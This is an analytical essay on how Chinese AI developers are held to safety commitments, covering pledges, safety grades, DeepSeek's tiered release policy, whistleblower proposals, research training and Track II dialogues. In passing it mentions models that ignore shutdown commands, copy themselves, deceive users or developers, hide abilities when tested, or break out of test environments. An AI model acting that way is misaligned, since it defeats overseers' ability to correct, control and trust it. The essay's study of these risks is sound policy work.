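Chinese developers have made two sets of safety promises that a critic could hold them to. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

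Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the domestic pledge of December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and do safety research. A failure to become more transparent is much harder to show than a failure to publish a document by a certain date, which is easy to check.

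Inside China, CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, is responsible for checking the domestic pledge. In July 2025 it said it would work with the signatories through disclosure, testing and verification. By then DeepSeek and other signatories had described how they were carrying out the pledge, but these were the companies' own accounts. CAICT has not published a list of which companies have kept which promises, and doing so would be awkward because the secretariat depends on their cooperation.

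AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. It also considered DeepSeek's absence from an expanded version of the domestic pledge in July 2025 significant. That may be unfair, because the new version may have been a plan for future work that no company had yet been able to sign.

Most of the information about Chinese developers' safety practices in 2026 comes from abroad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework and no clear channel for whistleblowers. Z.ai was therefore more than a year late with the main document it had promised in Seoul. DeepSeek received an F overall, and the other two a D-minus. The reviewers wrote that leaving everything to government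 guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI amounted to "complete passivity". Elon Musk's xAI also failed and the French company Mistral came last, so the reviewers were not especially hard on China.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, produced the broadest count of safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, China Economic Review reports. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for the specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of these had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

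These numbers cover only published tests, and companies may have run many others in private, as DeepSeek apparently did. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a *South China Morning Post* report, from unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks and not published the results. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published such tests, and it presumably includes many minor versions of the same model. Counting only each company's leading models since 2025 would be a fairer test of the pledge, and the results might well look better.

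This kind of work requires no special access. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues at American universities, scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. A few graduate students at Tsinghua could do the same for the 17 Chinese signatories, but no Chinese university appears to have tried. Scholars may be afraid to, may see little academic reward in it, or may think the pledge is too vague to score.

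The closest thing to a Chinese example is Zeng Yi, the head of a Beijing municipal institute, who was one of seven reviewers for the 2026 index. The other six work in North America or Britain. Zeng helped to grade DeepSeek, but the public doesn't know what grade he gave because the Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps individual ones confidential. There is no sign that taking part harmed him. Still, it took an American nonprofit to ask for the grades, and the averaging meant that he didn't have to defend his own.

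Others in China express doubts without accusing anyone. Concordia AI's newsletter observed in 2025 that Alibaba's safety practices were mostly about complying with Chinese rules, and that Alibaba's report on them did not discuss catastrophic risks. In December 2026 the business news outlet Yicai covered DeepSeek's new risk policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its reporter, Liu Xiaojie (2026), wrote that it remained to be seen whether companies would keep promises they had written themselves, especially when safety conflicted with profit. A reporter who can publish that doubt could probably also report that a company had broken its promise, if somebody supplied the evidence.

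### Opposing a release

No Chinese scientist or institution appears to have publicly asked a company to withhold a named model since 2024. The closest examples are general rules, which people can propose without criticising a particular company. These include the red zone of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council halt especially dangerous work.

Critics may also have had little to oppose. Withholding V4 Pro, for instance, would have achieved little, since open models with more dangerous abilities were already available. Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worried American companies. This excuse will no longer hold if Chinese models catch up. Shen reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (July 2026) that policy analysts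 thought regulation might soon change, because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were quickly closing the gap with the frontier.

DeepSeek's new policy could make it easier to oppose a release, because the company has described when it would hold a model back. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open model in an area is rated L1 there, and DeepSeek can release its weights under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open model, but not the leading closed ones, is L2. DeepSeek must then reduce the risks, test the model without its external guardrails, consider a phased release, and get approval from an internal ethics committee.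 A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area is L3, and DeepSeek will publish its weights only after showing that the remaining risk is safely below a red line. The red-line categories come from the framework of Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

An outside tester could now argue that DeepSeek had rated a model L1 when it should have been L2. DeepSeek has promised to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model, and a critic could check those statements. The safety margin for an L3 model would be much harder to dispute, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis. The ethics committee will also be mostly internal. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that its members will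 come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

L1 has a weakness that an independent critic might raise. It depends on what other companies have already released, so each dangerous open model makes it easier for DeepSeek to release a similar one. This logic is reasonable for any single release, since a second similar model adds little danger. But if every developer followed it, none would have a reason to stop until one of them released a model with irreversible consequences.

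### Opposing the state

Yaqiu Wang describes the case of Lao Dongyan, which shows where criticism becomes dangerous. In July 2024, the police ministry and the CAC proposed a national online identity system. Lao warned that it would greatly expand the state's control over citizens' lives, and lost her social media account for saying so. The system took effect a year later.

Lao's legal expertise did not protect her, because she was attacking something the state wanted to build. One of the two agencies behind it, the CAC, was also China's main AI regulator. A scholar who reports that a DeepSeek model ignores shutdown commands is criticising a company. If the same scholar wrote that the CAC approves models without checking for this, they would be criticising an agency that can delete the article.

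People can still come quite close to public criticism. Zhang Linghan said in her interview that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming. She was describing the system rather than complaining about it, but readers still learn about the gap.

The limit extends beyond surveillance. Wang writes that censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. None of her examples concerns catastrophic risk. This is consistent with Chinese scientists being free to discuss loss of control in general, though nobody has yet tested that freedom by blaming a Chinese ministry for the danger.

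### The scientists who condemned He Jiankui

The best evidence that Chinese academics can criticise in public comes from biology. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist on leave from a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Within about a day, 122 Chinese scientists had signed an open letter in which they called the experiment crazy and wrote that its ethics review had existed in name only. The government had not yet reached a conclusion, and that same day the website of the *People's Daily* had presented the births as a Chinese achievement, in an article it later deleted. The authorities halted He's work within days. Four Chinese bioethicists later argued in *Nature* that the government needed to overhaul its oversight of such research, and at the end of 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison.

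These scientists did not wait for permission to name a colleague and criticise the system that had failed to stop him. The suppression of independent organisations was well under way by 2018, so the episode is hard to attribute to a more liberal period.

But He Jiankui was an easy target in some ways. He had worked largely in secret, his university disowned him at once, and no ministry depended on his success. Foreign scientists were condemning him too, so his Chinese colleagues had good reason to protect their field's reputation. They could also agree quickly because biologists almost everywhere already thought it wrong to create babies from edited embryos. AI researchers have no norm so widely accepted. Moreover, DeepSeek is a source of national pride and, according to Graylin, partly state-owned.

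If a Chinese developer knowingly released a model that helped people make a pathogen, it seems quite possible that scientists would write a similar letter. But they would write it after the release, just as the letter about He came after the twins were born. To prevent a catastrophe, somebody has to object while the company can still change its mind, when the evidence is weaker and a mistaken critic looks foolish.

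### Private pressure and publicity

One can reply that public criticism is a poor substitute for the power Chinese regulators already have to make a company change course with a private conversation. Much evidence supports this. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers praised several practices that domestic rules had brought about at Chinese companies, and the institute pointed to binding requirements to label AI content and report incidents. The law firm Merits & Tree notes in its *人工智能月刊* (2026) that the first stage of a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products, a scale no nonprofit has ever matched.

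Even DeepSeek's ethics committee looks like a response to state requirements. It must have at least seven members, the same minimum as in China's national rules on ethics review.

Publicity has a mixed record in the West. It improved how OpenAI treated its own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) found that OpenAI was the only company assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after the press revealed how severely the policy restricted criticism of the company. Yet by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Critics could not hold these companies, probably the most closely watched AI developers in the world, to their most important promise.

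Chinese companies register their services and label AI content because regulators require it. No rule requires them to publish frontier safety results, and SemiAnalysis found such results for very few releases. So private pressure seems to work very well on matters that officials have decided to press, which have mostly concerned content. It can't replace public criticism when officials have overlooked a danger or would rather not deal with it yet.

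DeepSeek's policy came out about a week after Concordia AI's report, but publicity from the report probably didn't prompt it. A week is very little time to write a twelve-page policy and design a committee, and DeepSeek had commissioned the report, so both were probably parts of one plan. The failing grade in July and Fangcun's results in October may have encouraged that plan, as may regulators or foreign customers, but only people inside the company would know.

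Private pressure also fails to protect people who have already downloaded an open-weight model. If a regulator quietly tells DeepSeek about a dangerous flaw, the company can fix its own service and its next model. But a business in Brazil that downloaded the old model will keep running it, and won't know anything is wrong unless someone tells the public. Because Chinese models run on computers all over the world, keeping their risks confidential is a serious problem. Chang and Hsiao report experts' view that Beijing's caution leads companies to do this.

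### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators can only press a company about problems they know of, and employees usually learn of those problems first. In March 2025 a group led by Zhou Hui published the third version of its model AI law, which added an article on whistleblowers. According to AI Safety in China, Article 70 would protect people who report potential major harms, security risks or violations of the law. It would require companies and the central government departments in charge of AI to set up their own reporting channels, and it would punish institutions that retaliate.

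The violations it names include deliberately distorting safety assessment results. Covering this violation would be particularly useful in China because developers carry out the assessments that the CAC relies on, so an employee may be the only person who can tell the regulator that a company has falsified one.

The draft would mostly strengthen private pressure, because the channels it creates lead to the company and the government. An engineer who reported a danger to officials and saw nothing happen would still take a large risk by going to a newspaper. The channels might be enough to catch a company that hides test results from the regulator, but they would do nothing about a regulator that knows of the danger and prefers to wait.

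Zhou's model law is influential among experts but has no official status. In July 2026, the planning commission called for faster work on a national AI law. It is not yet clear whether that law will protect whistleblowers.

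## How people enter safety research in China

In China, testers, critics and whistleblowers mostly learn about AI safety at a university, from a professor who has a large say in what they study. Training is probably where Chinese institutions come closest to replacing nonprofits. But a university can produce excellent researchers without interesting them in catastrophic risk, and those who do take an interest have few places to work outside companies and the state.

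### From a WeChat post to a paid job

A Chinese student may well first hear about catastrophic risk from AI on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that AI Era, an influential WeChat account, published a faithful Chinese summary the next day. So the student can learn the main arguments without good English or foreign friends.

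Finding people to discuss them with used to be harder. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), a forum post written from China, described online safety groups made up mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. According to the post, Concordia AI was the only significant organisation, and it worked only on "field-building", which means recruiting and training people for a new subject. Only one group was doing technical work on alignment, funded entirely by its founder. This is one person's account, and part of it was probably wrong even then, since Concordia AI counted 13 relevant research groups in October of that year. But a student who didn't know any of those groups could easily have had the same impression.

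Universities now provide most of the early steps into safety research. A student who wants a supervised project typically asks to join a professor's laboratory, and may later get a doctoral place there. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab as one of the major academic groups now publishing on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Tsinghua also has several groups, including one led by Huang Minlie that works on large models.

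In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI also launched an AI safety hub that is closer to a Western programme. According to The Cognitive Revolution, an American podcast whose host attended the launch, speakers said they wanted to emulate Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which are shared workplaces for safety researchers. They counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide and hoped to join the best of them by sending students abroad and bringing foreign residents to Beijing. A European professor on the founding board is moving there. The hub belongs to a state university and is too new to have placed anyone in a job, but it weakens the claim that China has no dedicated route into the field.

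Most graduates who stay in safety research will work for a university, a state laboratory or a developer. Yang Yaodong's career shows how closely these employers are connected. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, he is an assistant professor at Peking University and chief scientist for the safety of language models at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He has also led alignment work on several Chinese models, including Baichuan2, which came from a start-up. A student in a laboratory like his can expect good contacts in all three kinds of institution.

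Developers have begun to advertise safety research jobs. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that ByteDance's research unit was looking for ten people. Graduates who want to work for neither a developer nor the state can try Concordia AI or a small testing firm such as Fangcun AI, but these organizations can't hire many of them.

### The Western route

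In the United States and Britain, people can enter the field without finding a professor first. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that take outsiders, pay them or cover their costs, and give them real work. Most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning, and several are specifically for people changing careers. The programmes usually admit people once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly, so a good candidate may have to wait months to apply.

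Severin Field took this kind of route, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a page from the American think tank IAPS. He wrote a master's thesis on the inner workings of language models, worked as an engineer at Intel, completed MATS, and then became a policy fellow. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes Brandon Sayler, who ran a student safety group at the University of Pennsylvania and had worked in management consulting. Programmes publish the biographies of people they accepted, so these examples don't show how many others gave up.

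People who enter safety research through a fellowship usually choose a subject before looking for a place to work on it. In China, people often find a place first, and their subject then depends on their supervisor. This matters most for people who become worried about AI after leaving university. A thirty-year-old American engineer can apply for a fellowship lasting a few months. A Chinese engineer that age would probably have to persuade a professor to take on an older doctoral student, or wait for an AI developer to advertise a safety job.

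Lao Mein's colleagues seem to have been in this position. When Lao Mein told them about AI risk, they generally found it interesting and said they might change jobs if a company working on the problem paid well. Then they went back to work. This is again an account of one workplace, but a paid fellowship is meant to recruit people like them.

Chinese students can't rely on foreign programmes to fill the gap. American visa restrictions have in the past made it hard for MATS to bring Chinese scholars to the United States, and the Overseas NGO Law would make it difficult for a foreign programme to open a branch in Beijing.

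A doctorate gives students years to master a subject, compared with months in a fellowship. It is harder to say which route keeps more people in the field. Fellowship organizers know whom they admitted and can ask them later what they do, but nobody seems to have counted how many Chinese students who write a safety paper are still working on safety five years later.

### Papers and research groups

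Concordia AI's counts are the best available measure of the field's size.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 | 13, by a looser standard |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The older figures come from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and the newer ones from its July 2026 edition, as reported by EconoTimes. China's monthly output of safety papers has nearly quadrupled in about two years. The host of The Cognitive Revolution guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between fifty and a few hundred such papers a month. If that is roughly right, China's output is smaller but no longer tiny by comparison.

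These numbers depend on what Concordia AI counts as safety research. In 2024 it counted papers and preprints about the safety of large models, or of AI models for scientific research, if Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The topics included alignment, resistance to attack, dangerous abilities, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They also included a broad category called systemic safety, which ranged from the misuse of AI in chemistry to watermarks and deepfake detection.

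A paper on watermarking a chatbot's text therefore counted, while a careful study of deception in a small model did not. If Concordia AI still uses similar rules, some of the 57 papers have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the total omits some useful work.

A "key group" needed at least one senior researcher with three such papers in a year. Concordia AI counted researchers as senior if they were among the last two or three authors, where the people who guided the work usually appear. The number of key groups fell from 13 to 11 in 2024 because Concordia AI raised its standard, even though more Chinese groups were becoming interested in safety.

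Three papers a year is not many for a large laboratory, so one can qualify as a key safety group while most of its members work on something else. The Berggruen Institute credits Yang, for example, with more than 100 publications at leading conferences and journals, on subjects that include robotics as well as alignment. A group's safety researchers may also work outside China, as those in the ByteDance group on the 2024 list did. They were in the United States.

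None of this shows how many people work in the field, because a paper may have a dozen authors, some of whom will never write about safety again.

### Publications, grants and pay

Academics need publications, and some safety problems produce them faster than others. A researcher who finds a new way to jailbreak a model can report its success rate and perhaps publish a conference paper within months. Working out how a terrorist would actually use a model takes longer, may depend on information that nobody should publish, and doesn't obviously fit any conference. Universities will therefore tend to produce more research that can be published quickly. But the pressure to publish also gives professors a reason to disclose the flaws they find, while a company can tell its researchers not to.

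Grants also affect what people study. In 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, one of the government's main funders of basic research, proposed a programme of six projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each. Two of the six topics applicants could choose from were directly relevant to safety: aligning large models with human values and automatically evaluating generative models. Even if all six projects had been on safety, their funding would have totalled about $420,000.

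That was one small programme, and laboratories have other sources of money. But its topics show how a funder can support alignment without asking for work on catastrophic risk. Making a chatbot follow the state's content rules is also a form of alignment, and a professor applying for the money has no particular reason to work on catastrophic risk instead.

Pay probably draws many of China's best graduates to AI developers, where Western fellows often end up too. But an American researcher who falls out with a company can look for work at METR, Redwood Research or another nonprofit. A Chinese researcher in the same position could go back to a university or join a state laboratory, but would then depend on the state, which may be supporting the company. People who can't see where they would work next are unlikely to criticise their employer loudly.

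### Whether scale and prestige are enough

Defenders of the universities can reply that scale and prestige matter more than special programmes. Ambitious students follow famous professors, and many Chinese safety researchers are well regarded. In 2024, eight of the 11 key groups had a leading safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2 per cent in their field. *The State of AI Safety in China* treats these honours as a sign of good work to come, but notes that such measures are incomplete and out of date. The honours mostly reward earlier research on other subjects, but they show that able people have moved into safety.

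The Western arrangement also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers who avoid universities because academic publishing is slow and they expect powerful AI soon. In it, the researcher David Krueger says many people feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Chinese doctoral students have less reason to feel this way, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. A university group with enough hardware can examine their inner workings without joining the developer.

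Prestige also makes safety research more socially acceptable. Lao Mein thought that its association with effective altruism, a mostly Western movement that looks for the most efficient ways to do good, held safety back in China. By Lao Mein's account, Chinese colleagues found the movement's outlook naive, and people suffer more for holding strange ideas there than in America. A commenter who had left China in 2015 disagreed, saying they knew many young Chinese people with similar altruistic aims. Either way, a student who joins a respected laboratory at Tsinghua can study loss of control without joining a movement.

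This reply is convincing for problems that somebody has already defined. Chinese groups have produced papers on models that copy themselves, deceive users, or behave better when they recognise a test. At an event around the World AI Conference in July 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution saw a talk on an idea that looked more original. Many large models are divided into parts called experts, only some of which are active at any moment. The researchers proposed isolating dangerous abilities in particular experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove.

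If it works, the method would be especially useful to Chinese developers that release open-weight models. Anthropic and the American firm AE Studio published a similar approach in the same month, so neither team likely copied the other, although both could have drawn on a 2024 paper. The Chinese team doesn't appear to have published its results, so outsiders can't yet judge them.

Prestige is less helpful to someone who wants to work on an unpopular problem. The podcast's host thinks essentially the whole Western safety field came from nonprofits where a few eccentric people persuaded a rich donor to fund them, then pursued an unfashionable idea for a decade. This leaves out the academics who contributed, but it fairly describes an opportunity that Chinese universities rarely offer. He also asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on safety whether colleagues spent lunch comparing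 their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that.

Researchers can do useful work on preventing a catastrophe without fearing one. A good test for deception, for example, works whatever its inventor believes. But people who took up the subject for publications may leave when grants move to other subjects, and they have little reason to spend years on a danger that no funder has identified. The Tsinghua hub could change this if it lets residents choose their own problems and supports them while they have nothing to publish. If professors assign the problems, the hub will mostly add more positions like those China already has.

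## Unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign experts

The professors who supervise much of China's safety research also hold most of the unofficial talks with foreign experts. Their ties to the state are partly an advantage, because foreigners who want Chinese officials to hear their views need to talk to people those officials listen to. But the ties also limit what the professors can reveal or dispute.

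### How a Track II meeting works

Think tanks and universities organise most Track II meetings, often in pairs, with a partner in each country choosing its own team. Participants are mainly scholars, retired officials and former military officers, and they speak only for themselves. If serving officials come too, diplomats call the meeting "Track 1.5". Organisers typically raise money from foundations or use their own budgets, and they seldom publish what a meeting cost. Chinese professors at public universities generally need permission to travel abroad, so the authorities can stop them from going even if a foreign foundation pays for the flight.

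Most meetings leave no public record of who said what. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, attended several such meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she says people can be more candid because they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Other organisers want a public text, which every participant has to be able to defend at home.

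Direct military talks between the US and China stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, once the top China official on the US National Security Council, told NPR that the US side used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks could resume, at what level and on what topics. It then took the results back to official channels and negotiated there, and in 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks. This presumably worked because the Chinese participants could report to decision-makers. Even an honest independent critic would have been little use to Beran without such contacts.

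### The main channels

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its most concrete product is a shared glossary of AI terms, published in 2024. A glossary helps because two delegations can agree on a sentence about AI *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", and understand it differently. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with the American participant R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of Track II talks on AI and national security and discusses AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks as shared concerns.

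Track II participants also claim some credit for a bigger result, the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet Track II dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, instead credits a meeting between the two governments in May 2024. Both may be right, since the unofficial talks could have helped prepare the agreement that officials later settled. But Shanahan has a reason to think highly of meetings he attended, and outsiders can't check their records. The agreement was also fairly easy to reach, because neither government seems to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear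 launch.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum convenes, are more public. The Chinese participants have come mainly from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. At the Beijing session in March 2024, which BAAI co-hosted, the scientists signed a statement listing five red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers.

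Sixteen months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used the term "red lines" in their risk framework, and DeepSeek took its own red-line categories from that framework in December 2026. The scientists' wording may have reached a company's rules this way, but the term was already common, and the two organizations could have found it elsewhere.

The largest of these efforts is the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organised in April 2025 and May 2026. It is closer to Track 1.5, because staff of several governments took part. The second meeting led to Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yao, Zhou Bowen of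 Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Other contributors came from CAICT, Fudan University, Zhejiang University, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. None came from DeepSeek or Moonshot, although their models are among those that worry testers most.

The report lists the research problems that scientists in rival countries consider most urgent. One is how to test a model that recognises the test and hides what it can do. Another is how to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. The report recommends retraining open-weight models for harm before their release, to see how dangerous someone else could make them. It also recommends research on removing dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that users can't easily train it back in. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt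 them.

Casper and Mindermann describe the result as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so no government or company has promised to follow it. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A list of research priorities can't supply those incentives, but it can help a Chinese professor argue for a grant, because leading scientists in China and abroad have already endorsed the topic.

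In all three channels, most of the Chinese participants come from universities and state institutes, and a foreign organisation does much of the work of arranging the meetings. Chinese institutions could host more meetings themselves, as BAAI has already done. But some Western scientists would probably hesitate to attend a meeting on AI risk that a Chinese state body had organised alone, just as Chinese scientists would hesitate if the host were the Pentagon. If the Safe AI Forum closed, China would still have enough qualified people to send abroad, but they would receive fewer invitations.

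### What Concordia AI adds

Concordia AI did much of the practical work on the Singapore report. Oskar Galeev, one of the three lead writers, works there. Two of his colleagues, Kwan Yee Ng and Jonathan Lee, served in the secretariat, and Ng also helped coordinate the writing. The other secretariat members came from a Singapore government agency and the Future of Life Institute. Concordia AI was apparently the only mainland Chinese organisation of its kind in the project.

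A famous professor lends authority to a text but rarely has weeks to spend on its drafts. Concordia AI has paid staff who can work on drafts in Chinese and English and who know both the Western safety organisations and the Chinese laboratories. Foreigners can also learn from its newsletter what Chinese experts are writing in their own language, which makes it easier to decide whom to invite.

The Brookings dialogue shows that a Chinese university can run a long-lasting Track II channel without Concordia AI as a partner. But Concordia AI is probably hard to replace in large projects that need a joint text. A university could hire people to do the same work, though it would have to reward them for something other than publications.

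### What a messenger can't say

Several Chinese experts published proposals for AI talks with the United States shortly before and during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The proposals, summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter, give some idea of what people in these dialogues can say openly. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that works with Brookings, called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic". She suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises simulating AI emergencies, work on shared terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to make the nuclear agreement more detailed and extend it to Britain, France and Russia. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses were unacceptable.

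Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but she warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank foreign analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay arguing that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies.

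A foreign government benefits from knowing that a think tank so close to the security services takes loss of control seriously. An independent Chinese nonprofit could have written a better essay, but that essay would have revealed much less about official thinking. Cai's warning is also informative, because it probably describes what Chinese negotiators would refuse.

By November the two governments had agreed on a channel for incidents and the Americans expected to exchange testing methods, so two of Xiao's four suggestions had made progress. Officials may not have got these ideas from her, since American experts had similar ones and an emergency line is an obvious proposal.

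In the newsletter's summaries of these proposals, no expert asks a Chinese ministry or developer to change anything first. The experts disagree with one another about priorities, but they do not dispute their government's conduct.

The Singapore report is better evidence that people from state institutions can contradict powerful interests. China's leading developers depend on releasing open-weight models, and Fu Ying has defended the practice. Yet the report warns that once developers release a model's weights, the model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". Researchers from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed, as did an Alibaba employee. They took part as individuals and may not agree with every sentence, but their names appear in a document that treats the usual Chinese way of releasing models as a serious problem. They were probably able to contribute because the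 summary of the problem blames no Chinese company.

Disclosing a particular fact is harder. Someone from a Chinese laboratory who knew that an unreleased model had broken out of its test environment would take a great risk by telling a room of Americans, whatever the meeting's confidentiality rules. Employees of American developers have also signed agreements that forbid such disclosures. But American participants can bring METR's report on what companies do with their internal models, and Chinese participants have nothing comparable. Because independent testing in China is weak, Chinese experts have less evidence to share at these meetings, even when they are willing to be frank.

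### Soviet scientists at Pugwash

Soviet scientists had the same problem. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, a state body, organised the Soviet delegations, and the Communist Party approved who could go. American officials often suspected that the conferences served Soviet propaganda.

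Some ideas from Pugwash did reach Soviet leaders. In the early 1960s the superpowers were trying to ban nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how to detect underground explosions. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three of these stations on Soviet territory. The two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and their 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need the black boxes.

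Agreement on missile defence took longer. American scientists argued at Pugwash in 1964 that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Most Soviet participants found this strange at first. Premier Kosygin still rejected the argument when he met President Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

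Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who used Soviet archives for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet policy. There are good reasons to doubt how much they helped. The Soviet defence system around Moscow worked poorly, and by 1969 the United States was planning one that might have been better. Soviet leaders could have wanted the treaty for those reasons even if no scientist had gone to Pugwash. The scientists' main contribution may have been to give the leaders a respectable argument for a decision they had other reasons to make.

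Evangelista also explains why a closed political system can make such contacts unusually powerful. Few people can reach the leaders, but if one of them convinces the leaders, no legislature or lobby is likely to stop the new policy. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, had such access to Gorbachev. In 1986 he and an American nonprofit, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitoring for decades. As in today's AI dialogues, a foreign nonprofit was working with a state institution.

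The worst failure of scientists as messengers followed an accidental anthrax leak from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people in 1979. In 1988 Soviet health officials came to the United States and told American scientists that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, which convinced some of them. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and American and Russian researchers confirmed the leak in *Science* in 1994. Some of the Soviet officials may have believed their account, but the Americans had no independent organisation in the Soviet Union to check it with.

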